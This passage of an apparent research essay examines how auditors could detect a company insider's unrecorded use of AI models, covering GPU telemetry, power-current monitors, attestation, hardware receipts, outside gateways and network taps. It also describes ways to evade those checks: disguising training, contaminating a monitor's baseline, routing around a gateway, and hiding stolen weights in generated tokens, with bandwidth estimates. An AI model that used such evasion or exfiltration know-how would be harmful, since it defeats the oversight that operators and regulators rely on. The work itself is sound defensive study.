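These checks would help to identify the company behind an account in an unfamiliar name, but they would do little to detect the missing week. A threshold meant for the largest training runs would be far too high to catch it, since a run of 10²⁶ calculations takes nearly 800 times as many chip-hours. The provider would also only need to establish that its customer is Anthropic, not which of Anthropic's employees is using the chips.

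An insider could also open an account at a provider that nobody thinks to ask for records, and pay for it privately. At $3 per chip-hour, the missing week costs $504,000. Sean puts Anthropic's computing bill for the third quarter of 2026 at $9.86 billion, about 20,000 times as much. Even a payment from company funds might therefore be too small for a financial auditor to care about. But the insider would have to copy the model's weights to the new provider, and that might leave a clearer trace than the payment.

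### Confidentiality

An AI company has good reasons not to want its cloud providers to share information about it with outsiders. How many chips it uses, and when, can reveal that it is training a new model or how well its products are selling. According to Rijo, Anthropic blacked out the price of each group of chips and the amounts of capacity that unlock Amazon's funding in its public filing. Forlini reports that Anthropic also sees a risk that the providers themselves could "gain insight" into its computing needs and use it to compete.

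One reply is that an auditor needs only totals, which the provider would release with the customer's consent. Chip-hours by type and month contain no prompts, code or weights, and the provider already has them for billing, so a competitor learns nothing new. The auditor would have to keep them confidential, as a financial auditor does with figures that rivals would want. Heim and colleagues also think providers can support oversight without looking at customers' data.

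The reply is persuasive for capacity, undisclosed accounts and large training runs, because an auditor can check all three with totals. It doesn't help much with the missing week, which an auditor can find only by comparing individual machines over short periods. Records this detailed reveal much more about how a company works, and might include how long each training run lasted and how often it failed.

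An auditor could limit the disclosure by asking for detailed records of a few weeks chosen at random, but a sample of four weeks out of 52 has only about an 8 percent chance of including a single missing week. Automatically comparing every machine in every week and showing the auditor only the mismatches would probably be better. The provider would supply the hours in which each machine was busy, and the company would supply its declared jobs. Neither would see the other's list, so the provider would learn nothing about the jobs, which should matter to a company that regards its provider as a rival.

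If the company can decide each year whether its providers may answer auditors, a senior insider with something to hide can find a reason to refuse. The company could instead consent in the rental contract, before there is anything to hide. A later attempt to withdraw consent would then be a warning sign, like a manager's unreasonable request in a financial audit to leave one bank off the list.

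## What could measurements of the chips confirm?

If an AI company owns its chips, or its cloud provider keeps no records of individual machines, an auditor could try to measure the chips directly. Even an unlogged request runs on a chip and uses electricity. The auditor has three possible sources of measurements, which differ mainly in who controls the measuring.

| Source | Who controls the reading | What it reveals |
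|---|---|---|
| Counters built into the chip | Whoever runs the machine's software, often the AI company | How busy and hot the chip is, and how much power it draws |
| A sensor on the power supply | The auditor, who owns the sensor | The current or power that the chip draws from moment to moment |
| Attestation | The chip maker, whose keys stand behind the signature | Which software the machine loaded |

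### The chip's own counters

Nvidia's chips have built-in counters for things like power draw, temperature and memory use. Software can read them once a second without slowing the chip. The readings contain no prompts, code or weights, but they give a good idea of what the chip is doing.

Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used nine of these counters to tell training from other work. They recorded 1,404 runs on nine models of Nvidia chip, and their classifier was right 98.2 percent of the time. It works partly because training on a piece of text uses about three times as much energy as inference (running a finished model to get answers) on the same text. Both require a forward pass through the model's weights, but training adds a backward pass, which works out how to change the weights and takes about twice as much computation as the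 forward pass.

The two researchers then spent five rounds disguising training to fool their own classifier and retraining it on those disguises. It learned to catch every disguise it had seen. In the last round, they designed disguises with full knowledge of how the previous classifier worked, and the new classifier caught only 43 to 87 percent of those it had not seen.

All these results assume that the readings are genuine. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) point out in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* that software the company controls could report made-up numbers, or replay readings from permitted work while something else runs. No classifier can correct for fabricated or replayed readings. Ansari considers the existing counters the weakest basis for metering a dishonest company, because their designers meant them for debugging.

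Rahman and Tajdari therefore call for a way of reading the counters that the company cannot alter, a signature on the readings, and a check that nobody has replaced the monitoring program. Without these, the readings are just another record that the company could alter. A cloud provider can read the counters itself if it runs the underlying machine and its customer controls only the programs.

### A sensor on the power cable

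An auditor who brings a sensor does not have to trust the company's software. Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a Rogowski coil, a loop that senses changing current by the magnetic field the current produces, around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 chip. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 AI models and 25 kinds of non-AI activity, taking 10 million readings a second. Their classifier separated training, inference and other work with 97 percent accuracy, even on models it had not been trained on. The clearest sign of training was a brief dip in power when the chip updated the model's weights.

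They also recorded training under four disguises. For each disguise, they tested a classifier trained on only the other three. It caught at least 99 percent of the recordings for three of the disguises but only 48 to 88 percent for the fourth. Adding a rule that detected the dip in power raised detection of the fourth to at least 98 percent. The disguises slowed training by 28 to 69 percent.

The auditor needs physical access to the machine, and probably a continuous presence on site. A meter on the whole building would be much simpler to install. In large training runs, the chips alternate between computing and exchanging results about once a second. Kimpson and colleagues looked for that rhythm in simulated power data and detected at least 96 percent of undisguised training runs at a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. But they had no measurements from a real building, and other equipment with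 a similar rhythm could set off the detector.

None of these detectors would find the missing week, however accurate they became, because they look for training and the insider was using a finished model. The research focused on training because proposed treaties would limit it. An access auditor needs a way to detect any use that the company has not declared.

### A monitor that knows only declared work

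*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) describes a way to check whether a chip is doing the work the company declared. The auditor records the chip's supply current while it does that work, fits a statistical model to the recordings, and uses the model to check later recordings for differences. The model needs no examples of forbidden work, so the auditor does not have to guess what an insider might do.

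Kimpson tested the idea on one H200, using 23.4 hours of recorded current. The declared work was reading prompts, generating answers and sitting idle. The model scores each five-second window of current by how much it differs from the declared work. The threshold is the score that 5 percent of windows exceed in a separate set of recordings of declared work. In continuous use, a new window starts every second, and the monitor raises an alarm when three of five consecutive windows exceed the threshold.

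The model flagged at least 99.9 percent of the windows that contained training, including training under five kinds of disguise. As a continuous monitor, it also caught all 188 test episodes in which training alternated with declared work. Some episodes lasted only five seconds, and the median delay before an alarm was 3.0 seconds. The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

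That last result is weaker than it sounds, because the chip was idle for 8.35 of those hours and generated answers for only 28 minutes. The monitor raised no alarms during those minutes, but that is too short a test to rule out six false alarms an hour. Even one false alarm per chip every 8.8 hours would add up to more than 110 an hour across 1,000 chips. An auditor would probably have to ignore isolated alarms and look for many chips departing from their declared work at once.

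An alarm means only that the work was undeclared. When the chip ran non-AI programs that were not in the declaration, the monitor was in alarm 99.8 percent of the time. This breadth helps an access auditor. If the company had declared the 1,000 chips idle and then used them to answer prompts for a week, the monitor would probably have raised an alarm within seconds. Kimpson did not test that case, but a version of the monitor that recognized only answer generation was in alarm 99.97 percent of the time when the chip was idle, so idling and answer generation look very different.

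The test used one chip and one model with 168 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. A company serving many models would have to declare far more kinds of work, and the auditor would need recordings of each one. Kimpson did not test how quickly that burden grows.

### A contaminated baseline

The most worrying failure for an auditor can happen before monitoring begins, because the baseline recordings come from the company's own chips and the company controls what those chips do while the auditor records.

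Some mistakes in the baseline are easy to notice. The monitor whose baseline covered only answer generation was useless on an idle chip, but this was what Kimpson calls a loud failure, because an auditor would have realized from the constant alarms that something was wrong.

A silent failure is much more dangerous. If the company runs training while the auditor records the baseline, the monitor can later miss hidden training and raise no alarm on declared work either. The threshold is the score that 5 percent of the baseline windows exceed, so once training makes up about 5 percent of them, the threshold rises to the scores that training produces. In Kimpson's test, adding 18 windows of training (90 seconds) to 340 windows of declared work (about 28 minutes) cut detection of the best-hidden run from 100 percent to zero.

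The auditor owns the sensor and takes every reading, but the company supplies the work used to record the baseline for comparison. Peregrine's auditors had a similar problem, because the company gave them the address they wrote to. An insider who was already using the chips during the recording might go undetected without even knowing about it, because that use would become part of the baseline.

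An honest mistake can do the same damage. Kimpson left idle time out of the recordings used to fit the model but kept it in those used to set the threshold. The monitor then missed all 188 episodes and raised no false alarms.

A monitor that flags nothing is therefore poor evidence unless the auditor has tested it. The auditor can test it with a positive control, which is work that the monitor should flag. The working monitor flagged every window of undisguised training, while the one that had missed all 188 episodes flagged only 0.17 percent. But a control can be too easy to reveal a monitor's weaknesses. The monitor with 18 windows of training in its threshold recordings flagged more than 99 percent of undisguised training but missed the best-hidden run completely.

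The control should be about as hard to detect as the use that worries the auditor. In an access audit, the control could be a run of the helpful-only model that the company and the auditor agree to leave undeclared. Kimpson also recommends that the auditor witness the baseline recording and spread it over several sessions. Baselines taken from about four minutes of a single day flagged 29 percent of the same kind of work on other days.

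### How much work a power meter can rule out

An auditor could also check compute accounting by using power readings to estimate how much work a chip did. Every calculation takes energy, so a chip's total energy use limits how many calculations it can have done. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) shows that this limit is loose, because the energy per calculation depends on things like the number format and the values the chip multiplies.

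They measured these differences on an Nvidia A100, which can do 312 trillion calculations a second in a common 16-bit format. Each 16-bit calculation took between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule). Suppose the company truthfully declares work that uses 42 percent of the chip's capacity, or 131 trillion calculations a second. That work might draw 143 watts more at the high end of the range than at the low end. The chip's overhead, the power it uses apart from calculating, is uncertain by another 41 watts.

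A company that did its declared work as cheaply as possible would then have 184 watts to spare for hidden work, and the total would still look honest. Hidden work can cost as little as 0.51 picojoules per calculation, so the spare power would be enough for

184 watts ÷ 0.51 picojoules ≈ 361 trillion hidden calculations a second.

That is 1.16 times the chip's full 16-bit capacity. The figure can exceed 1 because the hidden work might use a simpler number format that the chip processes twice as fast. Perhaps no real schedule of work could reach this worst case, but the researchers constructed a schedule that hid at least 41 percent of capacity. If the auditor can re-run the declared work to learn how much energy it should take, and has other information as well, the worst case falls to 5.9 percent.

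If the same 5.9 percent applied to a company with 72 million chip-hours a month, it could still hide 25 missing weeks of work. A meter on only the 1,000 chips would be more sensitive if the company had declared them idle. The 41 watts of uncertain overhead could then hide work using only about a quarter of each chip's capacity, by the same formula. The meter would detect a week of work at full speed, but might miss the same work spread over a month.

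### Attestation, step by step

Attestation gives the auditor a signed statement about the software on a machine. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, worked out much of how it operates on Nvidia's H100 chip from patents and intercepted messages, because Nvidia keeps most of the design private. In outline:

1. During manufacture, Nvidia burns a unique secret key into the chip. Only a security processor on the chip can use it.
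2. When the chip starts up, it checks that its firmware (its built-in software) has Nvidia's signature, and takes fingerprints of the firmware and settings.
3. The auditor asks for a report and sends a random number to include in it, so that nobody can answer with an old report.
4. The security processor puts the fingerprints in a report and signs it with a key derived from the chip's built-in identity.
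5. The auditor follows a chain of certificates from that key back to Nvidia, then compares the fingerprints with a list of approved ones.

The auditor needs a second report, from the machine's main processor (an Intel or AMD chip, for example), because that processor runs the programs that use the AI chip. This report contains fingerprints of the software that the machine loaded at launch. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how the two reports are used together on Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which release the keys for exchanging data only after the checks succeed.

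If the approved software always writes a log entry before it answers a request, a valid attestation report gives an access auditor a reason to trust that machine's log. But the report covers only that machine. If an insider starts another copy of the model on machines with attestation switched off, there is no report, and the auditor may not know to ask for one. The auditor also may not learn which version of the model was running, because the weights are data that the software loads, unless the software fingerprints them.

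The signature is only as trustworthy as the company behind it. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) argues that attestation shifts trust to the hardware vendor and whoever checks the reports. For an AI company that uses Nvidia's chips, this is an improvement on trusting the company itself. But Google designs its own AI chips, so in an audit of Google the key might trace back to Google itself. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) describes a way to recognise an individual chip by its timing, without any vendor's key. An auditor could use this to identify which chip answered, but not to find out what it had been used for.

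Attestation also has technical gaps. Large models run on many linked chips, and *The Serialized Bridge* (2026) reports that on Blackwell systems the customer cannot yet get attestation of the software and routing tables that manage the links. Gu and colleagues note that Nvidia's protections are not meant to withstand sophisticated physical attacks, such as opening the chip to probe its wiring. They also list security flaws that researchers have found in the Intel and AMD systems, which need timely updates. The auditor has to keep its list of approved software current with those updates, or it will accept versions with known flaws.

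### Receipts for work done

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes hardware, called FlexHEG, that would record the work itself. Each AI chip would share a sealed enclosure with a second chip, the guarantee processor, and all data and instructions would pass through that second chip. If anyone tampered with the enclosure, it would wipe the secret keys. The design would be open source so that outsiders could check it for backdoors.

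The guarantee processor would issue signed receipts stating what data the chip had processed and how. It could also combine receipts to keep their details private. If three chips contributed 2, 3 and 4 units of computation to a result, the combined receipt could give the total of 9, or confirm only that it was below 10.

Receipts would also make compute accounting more reliable, because the auditor could use the guarantee processors to confirm which chips had been idle instead of relying on the company's own figure. In the missing-week example, 1,000 supposedly idle chips would have receipts for seven days of work.

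A company could try to withhold those receipts. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, which calls them certificates, suggests that each chip could securely store a count of those it has issued. If any were withheld, the number received would fall short of that count. Alternatively, a chip could lose some of its functions unless someone confirmed that its certificates had arrived.

In principle, this hardware would pass the test that is hardest for a bank, because it would record the work whether or not the company declared it. But Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, estimate that adding it to all leading chip designs would take one to four years, and that older chips would remain useful for the most advanced AI work for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. The whole transition would therefore take 3.7 to 7.9 years from the day a chip maker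 starts on it. In April 2026, Ansari still rated on-chip metering as "requires R&D", a category for ideas that are plausible but lack working prototypes.

Adding a device to existing chips would be faster, though an attacker might disconnect it more easily. Changing the firmware would be faster still, but it relies on the chip's existing security. An auditor could also accept less than the full design. Petrie and Aarne think a seal that reveals tampering is enough for verification, whereas enforcing rules on future use may require hardware that disables itself.

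Some of the parts already exist. Petrie and Aarne mention a prototype that measures power from outside the chip, and two companies, Mithril Security and EQTY Lab, that were using existing secure hardware to document how a model was trained. *The Serialized Bridge* reports that Nvidia's B300 systems can put up to eight linked chips in one protected group. Both studies of the H200's current used a chip hosted by Amodo Design, which offers chips fitted with sensors for security research.

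### Who asked, and was it allowed?

Even perfect versions of these tools would leave out much of what an access auditor wants to know. Petrie and colleagues give the example of a chip that searches for security holes in a computer system. The computation may be the same whether someone plans to repair the holes or exploit them, so hardware measurements cannot distinguish the two. They also cannot show who benefits from the work.

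The missing queries are the clearest example of what chip measurements can't confirm. Suppose the helpful-only model is already running for an approved safety test, and the insider sends it 200 requests that the log does not record. The chip's counters would show inference, which the company has declared. The current would match the baseline, and the attestation report would list approved software. FlexHEG receipts would record a little more inference by a model that had permission to run. None of these readings, though accurate, would show which account sent the requests or whether anyone had approved them.

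If the company declared the 1,000 chips idle during the missing week, several of these methods could expose the insider's work, but if it declared that they were serving customers, that work would probably look normal. A helpful-only model may well have the same size and design as the ordinary version, in which case it should draw about the same power. An auditor could tell the two apart using a receipt with a fingerprint of the weights, but would still not know who had used the model or why.

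Hardware might eventually help confirm identity and permission too. Petrie and colleagues suggest that it could require an authenticated connection between a specific person and a model, mainly to stop developers from disguising parts of a larger AI system as separate models. They also describe chips that would not run certain work without a signed licence. With both features, a receipt could in principle identify the user and the approval. But if the AI company issued the identities and licences, a senior insider might get a licence for almost anything, or use a colleague's account, and the receipt would still be valid.

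## Could an independent second record be built?

No outside party normally keeps a record of a company's internal AI use, so an independent record would have to be created. US financial regulators have done something similar for clients of investment advisers. The law requires advisers to keep clients' savings at a bank, which is partly why an auditor can write to the bank about them.

### How the law created a witness

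An adviser who holds clients' money and writes the only statements they see can steal the money and report whatever balance the clients expect. Bernard Madoff did much the same until his fraud came to light in December 2008. His own firm supposedly held the clients' securities, and it sent them statements of trades that had never taken place. National Law Review's *SEC adopts Madoff inspired custody rules investment advisers* describes the tighter rules that followed about a year later.

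Even before the scandal, most advisers had to keep client assets with a "qualified custodian", such as a bank or a registered broker, according to the SEC's notice of the final rule in the Federal Register (2010). The custodian sent each client a statement at least every quarter, which the client could compare with the adviser's figures. But an adviser could send the statements instead if an accountant made a surprise check once a year. The SEC abolished that option, so the custodian's statement now has to go straight to the client. It also made the surprise check a separate requirement for some advisers with custody of client assets. If the custodian is the adviser itself or a related company, an accountant subject to PCAOB inspection must also report on its internal controls.

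The SEC received more than 1,300 letters about the proposal, most objecting to significant parts of it. A few commenters argued that some clients' desire for privacy should come first. The SEC replied that direct statements were worth substantially more than that privacy, and that a contract could restrict what the custodian did with the information. It dropped its plan to require surprise checks of advisers who have custody only because they deduct fees from clients' accounts. Ropes & Gray's *SEC adopts final amendments to the custody rule under the Advisers Act* (2010) notes that advisers to pooled funds with an annual audit do not need a surprise check either.

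Later proposals show that the law can also leave gaps or open new ones. In 2023 the SEC proposed to require a qualified custodian for almost all client assets but dropped the proposal two years later, according to Alston & Bird's *SEC withdraws multiple rule proposals* (2025). In October 2026 the SEC proposed letting advisers hold some crypto assets themselves in limited circumstances, though that proposal is not final. *SEC Proposed a Crypto Custody Framework for Investment Advisers and Regulated Funds* (2026) gives as one reason that custodians may not be ready to handle a new asset until many months after its launch. AI could have the same problem, because staff may start using a new model before any outsider is ready to record its use.

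A more basic difference between money and models is that model weights can be in several places at once, and using one copy leaves the others unchanged. A custodian's record of financial assets is nearly complete because the assets are in one place and move only when the custodian moves them. An outside record of AI use therefore needs a point that every use must pass through, and the designs below differ mainly in where they put it.

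### A gateway that someone else runs

The simplest design puts an outside firm between the users and the model. The firm's gateway records each request and passes it on, while the AI company keeps its own access log.

Gateways are an ordinary technology. *Evidence-Bound Gateway-Path Provenance for Third-Party LLM Inference* (2026) lists several commercial ones, including OpenRouter and Cloudflare AI Gateway, that send customers' requests to models from many developers and track usage. In an access audit, the developer's own staff would have to go through the gateway, and the developer could not change its settings.

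The auditor would then reconcile the two records. In this invented example, all four requests involve the helpful-only model, and the fingerprints are shortened to three characters.

| Time | Outside gateway's record | Company's access log | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14:02 | Account 417, helpful-only, 7c1 | Account 417, helpful-only, 7c1 | Match |
| 14:05 | Account 205, helpful-only, 2ab | Account 205, ordinary version, 2ab | Wrong model version in one record |
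| 14:09 | Account 291, helpful-only, e40 | No entry | Missing from the log |
| 14:11 | No entry | Account 388, helpful-only, 91d | Invented entry, or a route around the gateway |

The auditor checks each entry in the gateway's record against the log and finds that account 291's request is missing from the log. Checking the log against the gateway's record also turns up account 388's entry, which the gateway never recorded. This design would expose even the missing queries, which do not show up on a cloud bill or a power meter.

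Real records would never match this neatly. Requests time out, software sends them again, and clocks differ, so many mismatches would be innocent. Ghanem and Al-Bander want auditors to report both how much a check detects and how often it raises false alarms, because a check can catch everything by flagging everything. The ledger in the *Hearsay* study shows that such a comparison can do well on both measures, at least for short coding tasks.

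To protect any trade secrets or unreleased research in prompts, the gateway needs to keep only the account, the time, the model version and a fingerprint of each request. Each entry would take perhaps 100 bytes, so a million requests a day would take up about 100 megabytes. If the auditor later has reason to ask about an entry, the company has to produce a request with the same fingerprint. Someone could guess a short, predictable prompt by fingerprinting likely candidates, but adding a random value to each request before fingerprinting it would prevent this.

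Even so, the gateway has to read each request to compute its fingerprint, so an intruder there could copy every prompt and reply. If the company computed the fingerprints instead, the gateway would never see the text, but an insider could submit the fingerprint of a harmless prompt in place of the real prompt's fingerprint.

The operator might also collude with the company, particularly if the company chooses and pays it. *Evidence-Bound Gateway-Path Provenance* warns that a malicious gateway can switch models or fabricate usage records while returning a normal-looking reply. Proving which program the gateway runs does not show how it handled a particular request. A partial remedy is a surprise check, as in the custody rules. An auditor could send test requests from the company's own network without warning and see whether they appear in both records. This would catch a careless operator,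 but probably not one who left out a single executive's account. It would be safer for the auditor or a regulator to choose the operator.

Breakdowns are likely to be a bigger problem than delay. If the gateway fails, either staff lose access to the model or their requests go unrecorded. The company will want an emergency bypass, and the person authorized to use it may well be a senior insider. The outside firm should therefore control the bypass, or at least receive an immediate alert when someone uses it.

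The most serious weakness is that the insider could bypass the gateway by using a second copy of the model. The gateway would catch the missing queries, which go to the official copy, but it would miss the much larger run in the missing week if the insider used a second copy for it.

Registering work before it begins is one way to narrow that gap. *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (2026) proposes this for checking claims about AI systems that do research. An independent authority anchors the records before a run starts, and comparing them with the model provider's records can expose runs that someone left out. A similar rule could require an AI company to register every job with an outsider before its chips start work. A cloud provider's machine data might then show 1,000 busy chips with no registered job.

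### Fingerprinting everything that enters or leaves

Another approach is to put the recording point at the edge of the data centre, where it covers every copy of the model inside. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, describe a Secure Gateway Device for this purpose. They wrote for countries that might sign a treaty on AI, so the design assumes that neither side trusts the other's equipment. With an auditor in place of the foreign inspector, it would work as follows:

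1. The company's equipment decrypts an incoming request, and the device reads it before it reaches the chips. Replies make the same trip in reverse.
2. The device overwrites the parts of each message's header that could carry a hidden signal, using random numbers that both sides help to generate. It also releases messages on a fixed schedule, so that their timing carries as little as possible.
3. A processor that the auditor trusts computes a fingerprint of the contents and sends it to the auditor over a separate optical fibre.
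4. A splitter on that fibre gives the company a copy of the signal. The company can check that the fingerprints are correct and that nothing else is leaving.
5. Later, the auditor picks some of the fingerprints. The company has to produce the data behind them in a secure facility, which tests the data without showing it to the auditor.

This largely addresses the worry about theft. The auditor's processor reads the contents, but it can send data out only through a fibre that the company monitors.

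The auditor can challenge a random sample of the records. If 0.1 percent of them are false, 3,200 challenges have a 96 percent chance of catching at least one, however much traffic there is. But if 200 queries are missing among 10 million records, or 0.002 percent, the same number of challenges has only about a 6 percent chance of catching at least one. For an access audit, it would be better to require the company to supply a log entry for every fingerprint. A computer could then match the two lists in full and find any message missing from the log. Random challenges could test whether the entries are true, such as whether traffic labelled as a customer's really came from a customer.

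Employees normally work outside the data centre, so the missing queries and their answers would cross the device. So would the instructions that start the missing week, and any results the insider sends out openly. Cankaya and colleagues acknowledge that the device does not prevent hidden work and say it is meant to stop the results from leaving unnoticed.

An insider who controls the software that writes replies could hide results in ordinary answers to customers, by nudging the choice of words. The team estimates that even with good checks on the answers, about 0.1 bits could leak with each token (a word or piece of a word). A data centre with 200,000 chips, each producing 2,000 tokens a second, could then leak

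200,000 × 2,000 × 0.1 = 40 million bits a second.

That is a worst case, in which every chip is serving customers and the insider controls every reply. At that rate, the insider could smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days, or a page of text (about 24,000 bits) in less than a thousandth of a second. Faking hardware failures is much slower, at about 1,000 bits a day, but could still get the page out in just over three weeks.

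The device must also be the only way for data to leave. Cankaya and colleagues mention radio signals, power lines and heat as other possible routes, and a person could carry out a storage drive. Guards and cameras would have to cover these routes, and the device could not monitor a copy of the model in another building.

The team expects a demonstration device to cost about as much as a few months' work by a small group of engineers, with parts costing less than labour. The device would hold messages for perhaps 10 to 100 milliseconds to disguise their timing. Few people would notice the delay, since a model takes around 30 milliseconds to produce a single token.

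### Taps inside the data centre

Work that never leaves the building still sends data between machines. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes sampling this internal traffic with devices called network taps. The taps are one of six "layers" of verification in the report. The others are security features in the chips, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence services. Each complete layer is meant to be able to verify compliance by itself, so that the others still work if one has a flaw. A private auditor has no intelligence service, but could use versions of the other five.

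Taps would reveal the most if they sat between individual chips, or between a chip and its memory. Those links carry around a terabyte a second, and manufacturers often build them into the same package as the chip, so adding a tap would mean redesigning some of the world's most advanced hardware. Links between servers are easier to reach and carry around 100 gigabytes a second. Even at that rate, a tap would fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds, so it could keep only a random sample.

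The sample would include kernels, the small programs that tell a chip what to calculate. The auditor would re-run some of them on secure machines to check that they do what the company says, then try to confirm that the declared work accounts for all the traffic. The report calls this last step "an unsolved problem".

Sampling should be enough to notice the missing week. Suppose each server has eight chips and its tap keeps one second in every 10,000. The insider's 125 servers would yield about 7,500 one-second samples over the week, and if the company had declared them idle, almost any of these samples would be suspicious. But the missing queries took up one server for at most 6,000 seconds in total, so there is at most a 45 percent chance that the tap recorded any of them. A recorded second would look like normal use of the model unless the auditor could compare it with a full list of declared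 requests.

The report also suggests a test for supposedly idle chips. If the taps could send data as well as read it, they could fill most of a cluster's memory with random data and later request it back. Chips that return the data correctly cannot have had much memory free for a large model in the meantime. An auditor could repeat the test at unpredictable times.

A company would reasonably fear that the taps would spy on it or sabotage its work. The report recommends simple, open designs that both sides inspect, with physical limits on what each device can transmit. The auditor also needs assurances, such as seals that show tampering. A tap on encrypted traffic is useless unless the company shares the keys with secure machines that it helps to supervise.

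The cost depends on how much error the auditor will accept. Giving every AI chip in the world's data centres its own device would mean making and installing millions of them, while one per server rack would be far cheaper but less precise. The report focuses on thousands of chips running for several months. According to the report, external devices are best suited to cases where a small amount of undeclared work does not matter much. The missing week is a smaller case than that, and even a little undeclared work can matter a great deal in an access audit.

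Whistleblowing needs no new hardware. The report suggests letting employees see some of their employer's claims in confidence and meet inspectors regularly in person. A technician who saw 1,000 chips reported as idle, but remembered them running hot all week, could tell the auditor. How well this works depends on how many people know a claim is false and how loyal they are to the company. It is promising for the missing week, which probably took more than one person to set up, but much less so for 200 queries that one person typed alone.

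### Re-running logged requests

None of these records shows that an entry's description is true. The log may list account 205 as using the ordinary version of a model when it used the helpful-only version. An auditor can test this by sending the same request to a trusted copy of the model and comparing the answers.

Reproducing a language model's output on a second copy is difficult because the model chooses each token partly at random. It calculates a probability for every possible next token, then uses a number from a random-number generator to pick one. The generator starts from a number called a seed, and the same seed produces the same sequence of numbers. If the company records the seed, a second copy that uses it should make almost the same choices. Small differences remain because different chips and software can round numbers differently.

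*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) describes such a check, designed to catch an attacker who hides stolen weights in a model's replies. A separate verification server, with its own hardware and software, replays each reply and scores how likely an honest copy of the model would have been to choose each token. On the largest model tested, with 30 billion parameters, the check cut the amount of data an attacker could hide to less than 0.5 percent of what was possible without it, and it raised false alarms on fewer than 1 percent of honest outputs. In the paper's example, stealing a one-terabyte model would take more than 200 days instead of about one day.

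The same check could be used on account 205's entry. If the ordinary version normally refuses a request and the logged reply complies with it, the replay should give that reply a very low score. The check may also detect subtler substitutions. Rinberg and colleagues report that a closely related method could distinguish a model from a compressed version of itself within 300 tokens.

Checking a reply also costs less than generating it, because the server can process the finished text all at once instead of producing it token by token. Rinberg and colleagues estimate that generating a reply typically costs three to ten times as much as checking it. Checking 1 percent of requests might therefore add only 0.1 to 0.3 percent to the cost of running the model.

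Even a perfect replay tests only occurrence and accuracy, not completeness, because the auditor draws the sample from the access log and cannot draw a request that has no entry. Scher and Thiergart similarly argue that monitoring AI use under a treaty is difficult because inspectors first have to know about all of it.

An auditor can fix this by drawing the sample from a complete record of traffic, such as the outside gateway's. The auditor picks account 291's fingerprint and asks the company for the request, the seed and the model version. If the company has no entry for it, the auditor has found an omission. A false entry would pass only if its request matched the fingerprint and the replay reproduced its reply.

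Pairing the two records also helps detect invented entries. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* warns that a company could overstate its work by claiming to have run the same job more often than it did. An insider could account for the missing week in the same way, by copying thousands of genuine requests into the log a second time. Every copy would pass a replay because the original request and reply were real. The report suggests searching for near-duplicates, and a gateway's record would show that the repeated requests never arrived.

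Someone still has to run the trusted copy. Rinberg and colleagues designed their server to help a company defend against intruders, so the company could run it alone. In an access audit, that could let a senior insider control both the log and the test. Giving an outsider the weights, however, creates another copy for thieves to target. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes that the inspector supply and secure the machines, while the company controls the surrounding room and checks everything that leaves it. The machines might report only "pass" or "fail".

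### What exists and what is still on paper

The parts are at very different stages.

| Part | Status |
|---|---|
| Gateways that record requests | In commercial use for customers' traffic |
| Optical taps and hardware that fingerprints traffic | In use elsewhere, including financial regulation and military networks |
| Replaying answers with a recorded seed | Research prototype, tested on open models of 3 to 30 billion parameters |
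| Secure facilities for confidential tests | Pilot stage |
| Secure Gateway Device | Detailed design and software simulation, but no hardware |
| Sampling traffic between chips to verify all their work | Proposed, with the analysis unsolved |
| An outside-run gateway for a developer's own staff | Apparently not in use anywhere |

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes a pilot in which the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and OpenMined, a group that builds privacy software, used security features in existing chips to run confidential safety tests. A simulation by Cankaya and colleagues handled 39 million bits a second, while a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 billion. Cankaya and colleagues note that other teams have built devices that rewrite traffic at that speed, though not for this purpose.

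Replaying answers is becoming easier. Cankaya and colleagues cite work showing that a model can produce identical answers every time if it runs on the same hardware with the same settings. They also report that the Chinese developer DeepSeek has released software that does this for a large commercial model.

Scher and Thiergart thought in 2024 that most of the methods they reviewed needed years of research, but that physical access could often substitute for missing technology. Physical access should be easier to arrange for a company's auditor than for a foreign government. With existing parts, an outside firm could run a gateway in front of the official copies of the model, while inspectors and the cloud provider's machine data covered the chips that were supposed to be doing other work. The gateway would be the better check for the missing queries, while the inspectors and machine data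 would be better for the missing week.

The company can end a voluntary arrangement, though a contract could require the operator to tell the auditor and the board before the recording stops. An investment adviser covered by the custody rule has no such choice, because the law requires a custodian.

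## What do auditors of AI companies rely on today?

No law appears to require an AI company to let an outsider record how its staff use its models, so outside reviewers work mainly with evidence the company gives them. They also tend to ask whether a model is dangerous or whether the company's safety claims are true, rather than who has been using the model.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR, a research organisation that evaluates advanced AI models, has published some of the most detailed reviews. One examined whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), a small METR team spent 11 weeks on the review between August and October 2026. The team reviewed performance data for released and unreleased models, figures on training compute and staffing, and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 people. It estimated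 that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, though its estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis.

Most of this evidence came from Anthropic, and METR did not have unrestricted access to the company's internal systems or unreleased models. Reviewers in that position can check whether the figures agree with one another and with what employees tell them, but they would struggle to notice a project that the company left out of everything it supplied.

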